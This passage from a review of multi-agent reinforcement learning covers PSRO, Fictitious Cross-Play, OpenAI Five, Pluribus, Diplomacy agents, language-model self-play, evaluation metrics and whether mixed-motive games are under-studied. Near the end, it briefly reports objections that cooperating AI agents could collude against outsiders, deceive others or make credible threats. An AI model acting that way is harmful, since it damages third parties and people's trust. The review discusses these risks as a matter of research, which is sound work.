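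With more players or separate rewards, the payoff table itself becomes hard to fill in or solve. Six players with 20 policies each have 64 million combinations to simulate, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum table is PPAD-complete. With two opposed teams, an algorithm can avoid both problems by treating each team as one player, as Xu and colleagues suggest. The teammates must then draw the same policy from the mixture, which requires a shared random signal.

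Step 4 is also harder for a team, because finding a joint best response is itself a cooperative learning problem. Xu and colleagues prove that individual learners find the good action more easily against a fixed opponent than in self-play. In their game, a player facing a team of all ones prefers 0 if the chance that all its teammates choose 0 is above 1/(N + C). With three players per team and C = 1.5, this threshold is 0.22. If players start by choosing at random, the chance is 0.25, so they learn to choose 0, while in self-play the same players drift to 1. With ten players and C = 1, the threshold is 1/11 but the chance is only 1/512. The players then end up at all ones even against a fixed opponent, so PSRO would not find the winning response if it relied on such learners.

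Xu and colleagues tested the three-player version. PSRO with a Nash solver reached the good equilibrium in 102 steps, while the self-play methods had not reached it after 1,000. Their own method, Fictitious Cross-Play, took 85 steps. It trains two kinds of policy at the same time:

- The main policy plays against itself in about 20% of episodes. Otherwise it plays against past main policies and counter policies, more often against those that beat it. It never restarts from scratch.
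- Each counter policy starts from scratch, or from an early checkpoint, and learns to beat past versions of the main policy.

Fictitious Cross-Play trains a main policy against counter policies, which search for moves that a whole team has to make together. Playing against them pushes the main policy out of bad equilibria. The main policy keeps the skills it has learned, whereas PSRO retrains every policy from scratch. Xu and colleagues' theorems cover only self-play and fixed opponents, so the evidence that Fictitious Cross-Play converges comes from experiments.

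In one experiment, two teams of three fight on a grid. Agents trained by plain self-play stayed at the edge of the map and attacked anyone who approached, but never advanced. This is a local equilibrium, since an agent that advances alone faces three opponents. Agents trained by Fictitious Cross-Play learned to wait and then attack together. They scored 1832 on the Elo scale (a rating system from chess), compared with 1627 for the best of six other methods and 782 for plain self-play. The 205-point lead over the best other method corresponds to winning about 76% of games.

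The method also scaled to simulated football with eleven players a side. It won more than 94% of games against both the hardest built-in opponent and Tikick, an earlier agent that learned partly by imitation, and its average winning margin was at least 2.7 goals. The game was too complex for Xu and colleagues to estimate exploitability, so nobody knows how the team would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

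*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) shows that researchers are still working to reduce the amount of play that PSRO needs.

### Large systems that beat experts

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned to play Dota 2. In this game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The system trained mainly by self-play, with the current policy playing itself in 80% of games and past versions in the other 20%. Five copies of one network controlled a team's five heroes and received nearly identical observations. The designers subtracted each team's reward from the other's, which made the game zero-sum between teams. After ten months of training, the system beat the world champions 2–0 in a version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes.

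To find out whether people could exploit the system, OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of the 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 wins in which the human players abandoned the game. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it.

Berner and colleagues also trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings and about a fifth of the computing power. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, although it was not trained specifically to beat that version. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a team that switched from OpenAI Five's policy to Rerun's, while its opponent kept playing OpenAI Five's, would gain more than 0.96 out of a possible 1. OpenAI Five was therefore very far from a team Nash equilibrium, even though it was superhuman.

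Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained a population of 30 agents on a team game called Capture the Flag. Each agent played with and against others of similar skill, and mutated copies of better agents replaced weaker ones. On new maps, a pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game on average than a pair of human players. Two professional game testers also played against a fixed pair of agents, and after twelve hours of practice they won only 25% of games. Faster reactions and better aim account for some of the agents' advantage, but the agents still won more often than humans when the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level.

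AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II at a professional level, is less relevant here. Xu and colleagues note that one policy controls all the units on each side, so the game has only two players.

In 2019, Pluribus, a program built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player poker. Carnegie Mellon reports that in one kind of match, a single professional played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and in another, one copy played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. Brown and Sandholm (2019) note that efficient methods for finding Nash equilibria exist only for special classes of games, and six-player poker is not known to be one. Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* explains that the developers therefore aimed to beat humans in the long run, not to reach a particular kind of equilibrium.

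The same account uses a game on a ring to explain why an equilibrium might not help. Each player wants to be as far from the others as possible, so any equal spacing is an equilibrium. Three players who compute an equilibrium separately may choose different ones. On a ring numbered like a clock face, the first might plan for positions 12, 4 and 8 and take 12, the second might plan for 1, 5 and 9 and take 5, and the third might plan for 2, 6 and 10 and take 10. The gaps between them are then five, five and two hours, so the players are not in equilibrium even though each followed a correct plan.

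In the board game Diplomacy, seven players form and break alliances to win territory. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned by self-play, without human data, to play a version in which players cannot send messages. DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, a single agent trained on human games lost badly to six copies of DORA, but a single DORA agent among six agents trained on human games did no better than average. This suggests that the game has many equilibria and that DORA had reached one very different from how humans play, so how well an agent does depends partly on who the other players are.

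*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) used human games from an online Diplomacy site and had people try to exploit its agent.

### Language-model agents

Self-play is now also used to train language models. According to *SPADE* (2026), this is harder than training a game agent because rewards are rare, the outputs are discrete sequences, and the environment is open-ended language. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes work such as SPIRAL, in which a model improves its reasoning by playing zero-sum games like poker against itself.

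*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) compared choices of opponent and found that self-play worked best, raising the average win rate by about 30%. The trained agent won 54.76% of its games against GPT-4, a model from 2023. *MARSHAL* (2025) trained models by self-play on both cooperative and competitive games and found that the skills carried over to other multi-agent systems. All its games have two players, and it leaves larger games to future work because non-stationarity and assigning credit to individual agents become much harder.

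The evidence on games that mix cooperation and competition mostly comes from testing existing models, as in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025). *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a conquest game in which players negotiate in private while racing to complete secret objectives, and reports on over 1,100 games with more than 16,000 private conversations. Human players preferred simpler deals than the models did, broke more of them, and bargained harder, accepting 56.3% of offers without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6% for the models. When the researchers changed the models' prompts based on these findings, the models' win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. A gain this large from a prompt alone suggests that the original agents were far from a best response to their opponents, but it doesn't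 show that learning in the game would converge.

### Measuring success without knowing the equilibrium

A flat reward curve also does not necessarily mean that neural network agents have reached equilibrium. In Sidahmed and Chavdarova's rock-paper-scissors experiment, ordinary MADDPG agents kept repeating a few moves and tying, so their rewards levelled off although a better opponent could have exploited them. The rewards of agents trained with lookahead kept fluctuating, but their policies were close to equilibrium.

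Cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together, can reveal problems that do not appear during training. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners on a laser-tag game several times, changing only the random seed. On a small map, partners that had trained together earned a combined 30.44 points per episode, while partners from different runs earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On a map where agents saw less of the game, the loss was 71.7%. A parallel version of PSRO reduced these losses to 5.5% and 15.0%. Two tasks that required little coordination showed almost no loss.

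*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a related remedy for cooperative games, called Fictitious Co-Play. It trains an agent to be a best response to partners at different stages of learning, so that it can work with both beginners and experts.

Elo ratings reduce many match results to one number per agent, which can be used to predict win rates, but a single number cannot represent cycles. Suppose the pool contains one player who always plays rock, one who always plays paper, one who always plays scissors, and one who plays each move a third of the time. All four have the same average result, so they get the same rating, although each of the first three loses every round to one of the others and the fourth cannot be exploited. If we add a second player who always plays rock, the paper player gets the highest rating.

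The choice of score can matter in real experiments too. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained agents for the card game Exploding Kittens and tested them in 1.33 million games. The agent with the most total wins was not the one that beat the most opponents. Some training methods produced agents that beat weak opponents by wide margins, while others produced agents that narrowly beat every opponent.

Exploitability avoids these problems in principle because it measures a policy against its worst-case opponent. Lanctot and colleagues could compute it for a small poker game, where it ranked the methods differently from match results. Neural fictitious self-play ended up closer to equilibrium than PSRO, but PSRO won more from weak fixed opponents. In general, agents that learn to best respond to others can exploit the others' mistakes but have no guaranteed minimum reward (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2019,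 *Factorized Q-Learning for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*).

In larger games, researchers can only approximate exploitability. They freeze the policy, train a new opponent against it, and measure how much that opponent wins. In the three-a-side grid game, Xu and colleagues trained such opponents for 20 million frames and estimated exploitability at 10.6 for Fictitious Cross-Play, 21.2 for fictitious self-play and 28.7 for plain self-play.

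These figures are only lower bounds, apart from sampling error, since a better opponent might win more. In the ten-player game of zeros and ones, an opposing team of individual learners that starts at random would learn to play all ones and tie with a team of all ones. The estimated exploitability would then be 0, even though a coordinated team would win 1. The same problem occurred on a large scale with OpenAI Five. Thousands of human teams found few weaknesses, but one further training run produced an agent that almost always beat it. A low estimate is therefore convincing only if the search for a better opponent was strong, for example if opponents were trained from several starting points and for as long as the original policy.

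## Is the mixed setting really studied less, and why?

A common claim is that researchers study the mixed setting less than the cooperative and competitive ones. The claim is almost a decade old, and it usually comes without a count of papers. One explanation for the supposed gap is that agents in mixed games are hard to judge.

### What researchers have claimed since 2017

In 2017, Lowe and colleagues wrote that cooperative settings were the "most studied" and that many algorithms suited only one kind of interaction. As examples, they gave versions of Q-learning that assume the other agents are trying to raise the collective reward. They made these remarks in a short review of related algorithms and gave no figures to support them.

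In their 2019 discussion of applications, Zhang, Yang and Başar called the mixed setting "rather less explored" than the other two. In their discussion of theory, they called it "notoriously challenging and thus rather less well understood". *The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in MalmÖ (MARLÖ) Competition* (2019), which presents a contest built on 3D games, describes general-reward games as the most realistic for many applications but also notoriously hard.

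Xu and colleagues used the strongest wording in 2023, when they called mixed games "largely unstudied". Their mixed games were contests between two teams, and the gap they described was in the theory of whether self-play converges. They also listed successful experiments on such games, including hide-and-seek, Capture the Flag and Dota 2.

More recent versions of the claim concern benchmarks and training. In *Coopetition-Gym v1* (May 2026), Pant and Yu wrote that mixed-motive benchmarks had received "comparatively less systematic coverage", but they gave no count and were introducing their own benchmark. *Same Method, Different Task* (November 2026) describes a different gap, in which researchers use mixed-motive games to evaluate agents, including language-model agents, but not to train them.

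### What the available counts show

General surveys such as those by Zhang and colleagues and by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Based Game*, describe work in all three settings but give no count for the whole field. The clearest tally covers one subfield, methods for learning to communicate, which *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) sorts by the settings used to test them. All 32 methods in its table appear under cooperative settings, five of them also under mixed settings, and one also under competitive settings.

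This supports the claim that the mixed setting is studied less in communication research, but the imbalance is probably smaller in other areas. Researchers who study communication have a special reason to start with cooperation, because agents with a shared goal always have an incentive to exchange useful information, while self-interested agents may prefer to stay silent or mislead one another.

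Mixed environments are, however, the largest group in Li and colleagues' list of eight recent test environments, with four labelled mixed, three cooperative and one competitive. The mixed ones include a target-coverage task and an online role-playing world in which users can define the agents' goals. None of the four descriptions mentions a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all of them lose if everyone does so. The list also doesn't show how many researchers use each environment.

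The label that a benchmark gets depends on who applies it and on which agents learn, as the best-known suites show.

| Suite | Agents' interests | Label |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge | One learning team fights units that do not learn | Cooperative |
| Hanabi and Overcooked | All players share one goal | Cooperative |
| Multi-agent particle environments | Differ from task to task | Cooperative in Pant and Yu, competitive in *VS-Bench* |
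| Melting Pot | Dozens of small worlds that combine cooperation, competition and social norms | Mixed |
| Coopetition-Gym | Agents create value together and compete for shares of it | Mixed |

A StarCraft battle has two opposed teams, so it would be a mixed game if both sides learned. Most researchers control only one team, and the fixed enemy becomes part of the environment. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test suite for models that process both images and text, classifies the particle environments as competitive games, although Lowe and colleagues used them for their mixed cooperative-competitive experiments. Its three cooperative, four competitive and three mixed-motive games reflect its designers' choices, not how often researchers use each kind.

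The best figures on benchmark use come from *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022). Of 75 papers on cooperative learning, 37 used the StarCraft suite and 33 used the particle environments. Together, the two suites supplied about 67% of the evaluation data. Cooperative researchers had thus settled on common tests, which makes it easier to publish a new algorithm and compare it with old ones. The sample can't be used to estimate what share of all research is mixed, because it contains only cooperative papers.

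Counting papers would run into the same problem with labels. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines the mixed setting as all general-sum games, while *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) defines it as competing teams. Li and colleagues classify zero-sum games between two teams, including Dota 2, as adversarial, but Zhang and colleagues classify Dota 2 as mixed. One of the field's most famous projects is therefore evidence for or against the claim of neglect, depending on the survey.

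The size of a class of games is a poor guide to how much research it deserves, since most games with randomly drawn rewards don't resemble any problem that people want to solve. Such a game is almost certain to be mixed, while fully shared and fully opposed rewards are special cases. Judged by size, the mixed setting would therefore look neglected even if each setting had the same number of papers.

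### Where mixed games get plenty of attention

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied social dilemmas steadily since 2017. Economists and psychologists had long studied them as one-shot or repeated games with a few actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Pant and Yu describe how reinforcement learning researchers turned these games into sequential social dilemmas, which are small two-dimensional worlds where cooperating takes many steps. Gathering extends the prisoner's dilemma, and Wolfpack extends the stag hunt, a game in which hunters do best together but can safely catch smaller prey alone. Later games include Cleanup, where agents must maintain a public good, and Harvest, where they can exhaust a shared resource.

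The topic has branched out to include work on common resources, agents with different social preferences, and agents that exchange acknowledgments to encourage cooperation, as the reference list of *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) shows. Researchers also continue to propose learning rules for mixed-motive games, as in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025).

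Many methods change the rewards so that selfish learning leads to cooperation. Li and colleagues describe adding an internal incentive to each agent's reward. Suppose each boat in the fishery also values a fraction w of the other boat's reward. If the other boat fishes lightly, light fishing is worth 6 + 6w and heavy fishing is worth 7 + 2w, so light fishing is better once w exceeds 1/4. If the other boat fishes heavily, light fishing is better anyway. Both boats then fish lightly, and their total reward is 12.

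Changing the reward solves the designer's problem by replacing the game with an easier one. This works if one organization controls all the boats, but a crew that cares only about its own catch has no reason to adopt the new reward. Some of the research counted as work on social dilemmas therefore avoids the conflict between agents instead of explaining how they learn while it persists.

Melting Pot and Concordia have each had a public contest built on them. Concordia extended this work to language-model agents, and *Same Method, Different Task* mentions a comparison of people and language models in dilemmas over shared resources. Diplomacy has its own line of research.

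Theory has also grown since 2019, so the claim that theorists neglect the setting is less accurate now than it was then. In 2019, most of the positive results that Zhang and colleagues could report for mixed games were local or relied on restrictive conditions. The guarantees for V-learning and Markov potential games date from 2021, and the hardness result for two teams of two dates from 2026.

The answer therefore depends on what "mixed" means and on whether the question is about theory or experiments.

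| Meaning of "mixed" | Experiments | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Social dilemmas | Many since 2017, mostly in small simulated worlds | Mainly general-sum results that ignore what makes a dilemma special |
| Two opposed teams | A few very large projects, often under the label "competitive" | Sparse until about 2022, active since |
| All general-sum games | No reliable count | Active since 2021 for tables, still missing for neural networks |

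### Why researchers might avoid mixed games

Researchers have documented most of the difficulties below, but the idea that they reduce the number of papers is conjecture. One way to judge each explanation is to check whether the same difficulty also affects cooperative or competitive research, which has flourished.

A cooperative team has one return to maximize and a two-player zero-sum game has a winner, but a mixed game has no single score. Huh and Mohapatra (2023) note in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning: A Comprehensive Survey* that researchers may judge a group by its total welfare or by how its worst-off members do, and that the right solution concept is often unclear. Li and colleagues list several possible targets for mixed games, including Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimality, which means that no agent can do better without another doing worse. In the fishery, the best outcome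 depends on which of these standards is used.

| Outcome | Boat 1's reward | Total reward | Reward of the worse-off boat | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fish lightly | 6 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Only boat 1 fishes heavily | 7 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Each fishes heavily with probability 1/3 | 4.67 | 9.33 | 4.67 | 0 |

An algorithm that leads both boats to fish lightly is the best by total reward and the worst by Nash gap, so a researcher who wants to show progress must first defend a choice of score. Existing research fits this explanation, since many of the largest experiments on mixed games used team games, where the win rate is an obvious score. This evidence is only suggestive, however, because team video games are also popular and impressive to watch.

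**Equilibria of unequal quality.** *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) gives the choice between equilibria as one of two main reasons why general-sum games are hard, and warns that Nash equilibria can be "arbitrarily bad". This is a weak explanation for why mixed games are studied less because, as described earlier, cooperative games have the same problem. Unlike in cooperative games, however, agents in mixed games may disagree about which equilibrium is better, as the two boats do when each wants to be the one that fishes heavily.

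Huh and Mohapatra also point out that an agent's success is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on everyone else's policies. Suppose a researcher uses a pool of test partners to compare an agent that always fishes heavily with one that always fishes lightly. If all the partners fish lightly, the heavy fisher scores 7 and the light fisher 6. If they all fish heavily, the heavy fisher scores 0 and the light fisher 2. The heavy fisher therefore has the higher average score only when more than two-thirds of the partners fish lightly.

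There is good evidence from real systems, including the Diplomacy agent DORA, that an agent's performance can depend on which other agents it plays with. Melting Pot addresses this problem by testing agents in populations. The problem also arises in poker and in cooperation with unfamiliar partners, but researchers on cooperative games can often avoid it by testing agents only with the teammates they trained with.

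**A lack of standard benchmarks** was a more plausible explanation in 2017 than it is now. Mixed suites exist, although the evidence above doesn't show that researchers agree on which to use. It is also unclear whether the lack of benchmarks keeps the research community small or the small community produces few benchmarks. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, agree with earlier criticism that inconsistent baselines and large differences between implementations make algorithms hard to compare. This criticism applies to all of multi-agent reinforcement learning, so it can't explain why the mixed setting would get less attention.

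**Evaluation takes more work** when agents are tested with unfamiliar partners. With 16 algorithms, a researcher needs 16 tests if each algorithm plays only with copies of itself, but 136 to test every possible pair and 3,876 to test every possible group of four, counting groups that repeat an algorithm. Estimating exploitability also requires training new opponents.

However, cost could explain a shortage of large experiments but not of small ones, because small mixed games can be cheap to study. Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms on 20 environments under three kinds of reward, with seven random seeds each. The 6,720 runs cost $10,500 in total, or less than $2 each. These environments are abstract and have simple actions, and a game like Dota 2 would cost far more to study.

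Zhang and colleagues write that the mixed setting is challenging and "thus" less well understood, which implies that its difficulty is a cause. The hardness of finding Nash equilibria may well have put some theorists off. But cooperative problems can be even harder in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues note that finding a good joint policy is NEXP-complete when teammates have different partial views of the state. No algorithm can therefore solve every such problem in polynomial time, whereas the corresponding statement for Nash equilibria depends on the unproved assumption that PPAD differs from P. Cooperative research has thrived anyway, so worst-case hardness cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers also study the hardness of the mixed setting as a topic in its own right.

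Another reason, less obvious but perhaps more important, is that the most popular tools help cooperative research more. During training, a central program often has access to every agent's observations and actions. Zhang and colleagues explain that this greatly simplifies the analysis of cooperative learning, because theorists can then use results about single agents. It does not simplify the analysis to a comparable degree when the agents' goals differ.

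Lower demand may also help explain why the mixed setting is studied less. Companies that own all their agents have little reason to give them conflicting rewards. Zhang and colleagues' main practical example of cooperative learning is a fleet of drones, where one owner can give every drone the same objective. Their examples of mixed learning are poker, social dilemmas and Dota 2. This explanation is a conjecture, and it may be weakening as agents owned by different companies and people begin to interact. Li and colleagues already report work on advertising auctions, where bidders compete for space and the platform also has an interest in the outcome.

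### Should researchers give mixed motives more attention?

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, is the best-known argument for studying the mixed setting more. They observed that many AI milestones came from games of pure conflict, such as chess and Go, whereas real-world relationships almost always combine common and conflicting interests. They called for research on institutions that support cooperation and on abilities that help agents cooperate, including understanding others, communicating, and making credible commitments. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds this kind of research, was established in 2021.

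Dafoe and colleagues also discussed objections to their proposal. Agents that cooperate well may collude against everyone else, as companies do when they fix prices. Cooperative skills can also be used for harm. An agent that understands others well can deceive them more easily, and one that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. These objections suggest that researchers should measure the effects on outsiders as well as the rewards of the cooperating agents.

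Zhang and colleagues recall an older criticism that the main flaw of much early work on multi-agent learning was that nobody had clearly stated what problem it was meant to solve. More papers on mixed games would add little if they repeated this mistake, for example by reporting a higher total reward without saying why the total is the right measure.

*Same Method, Different Task* makes a narrower proposal for language models. It distinguishes games in which agents share one reward from games in which an agent can gain by defecting, and holds that "cooperation is only interesting when defection pays". It therefore recommends training agents on zero-sum games, where the conflict is easy to see, and on mixed-motive games in which an agent's reputation persists. Large-scale systems for training several agents together already exist, and redirecting them should take fewer resources than building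 new ones.

The proposal does not yet include evidence that agents trained in this way behave better outside their training games. The developers would also have to choose the training partners, and the fishery shows how much that choice can matter.
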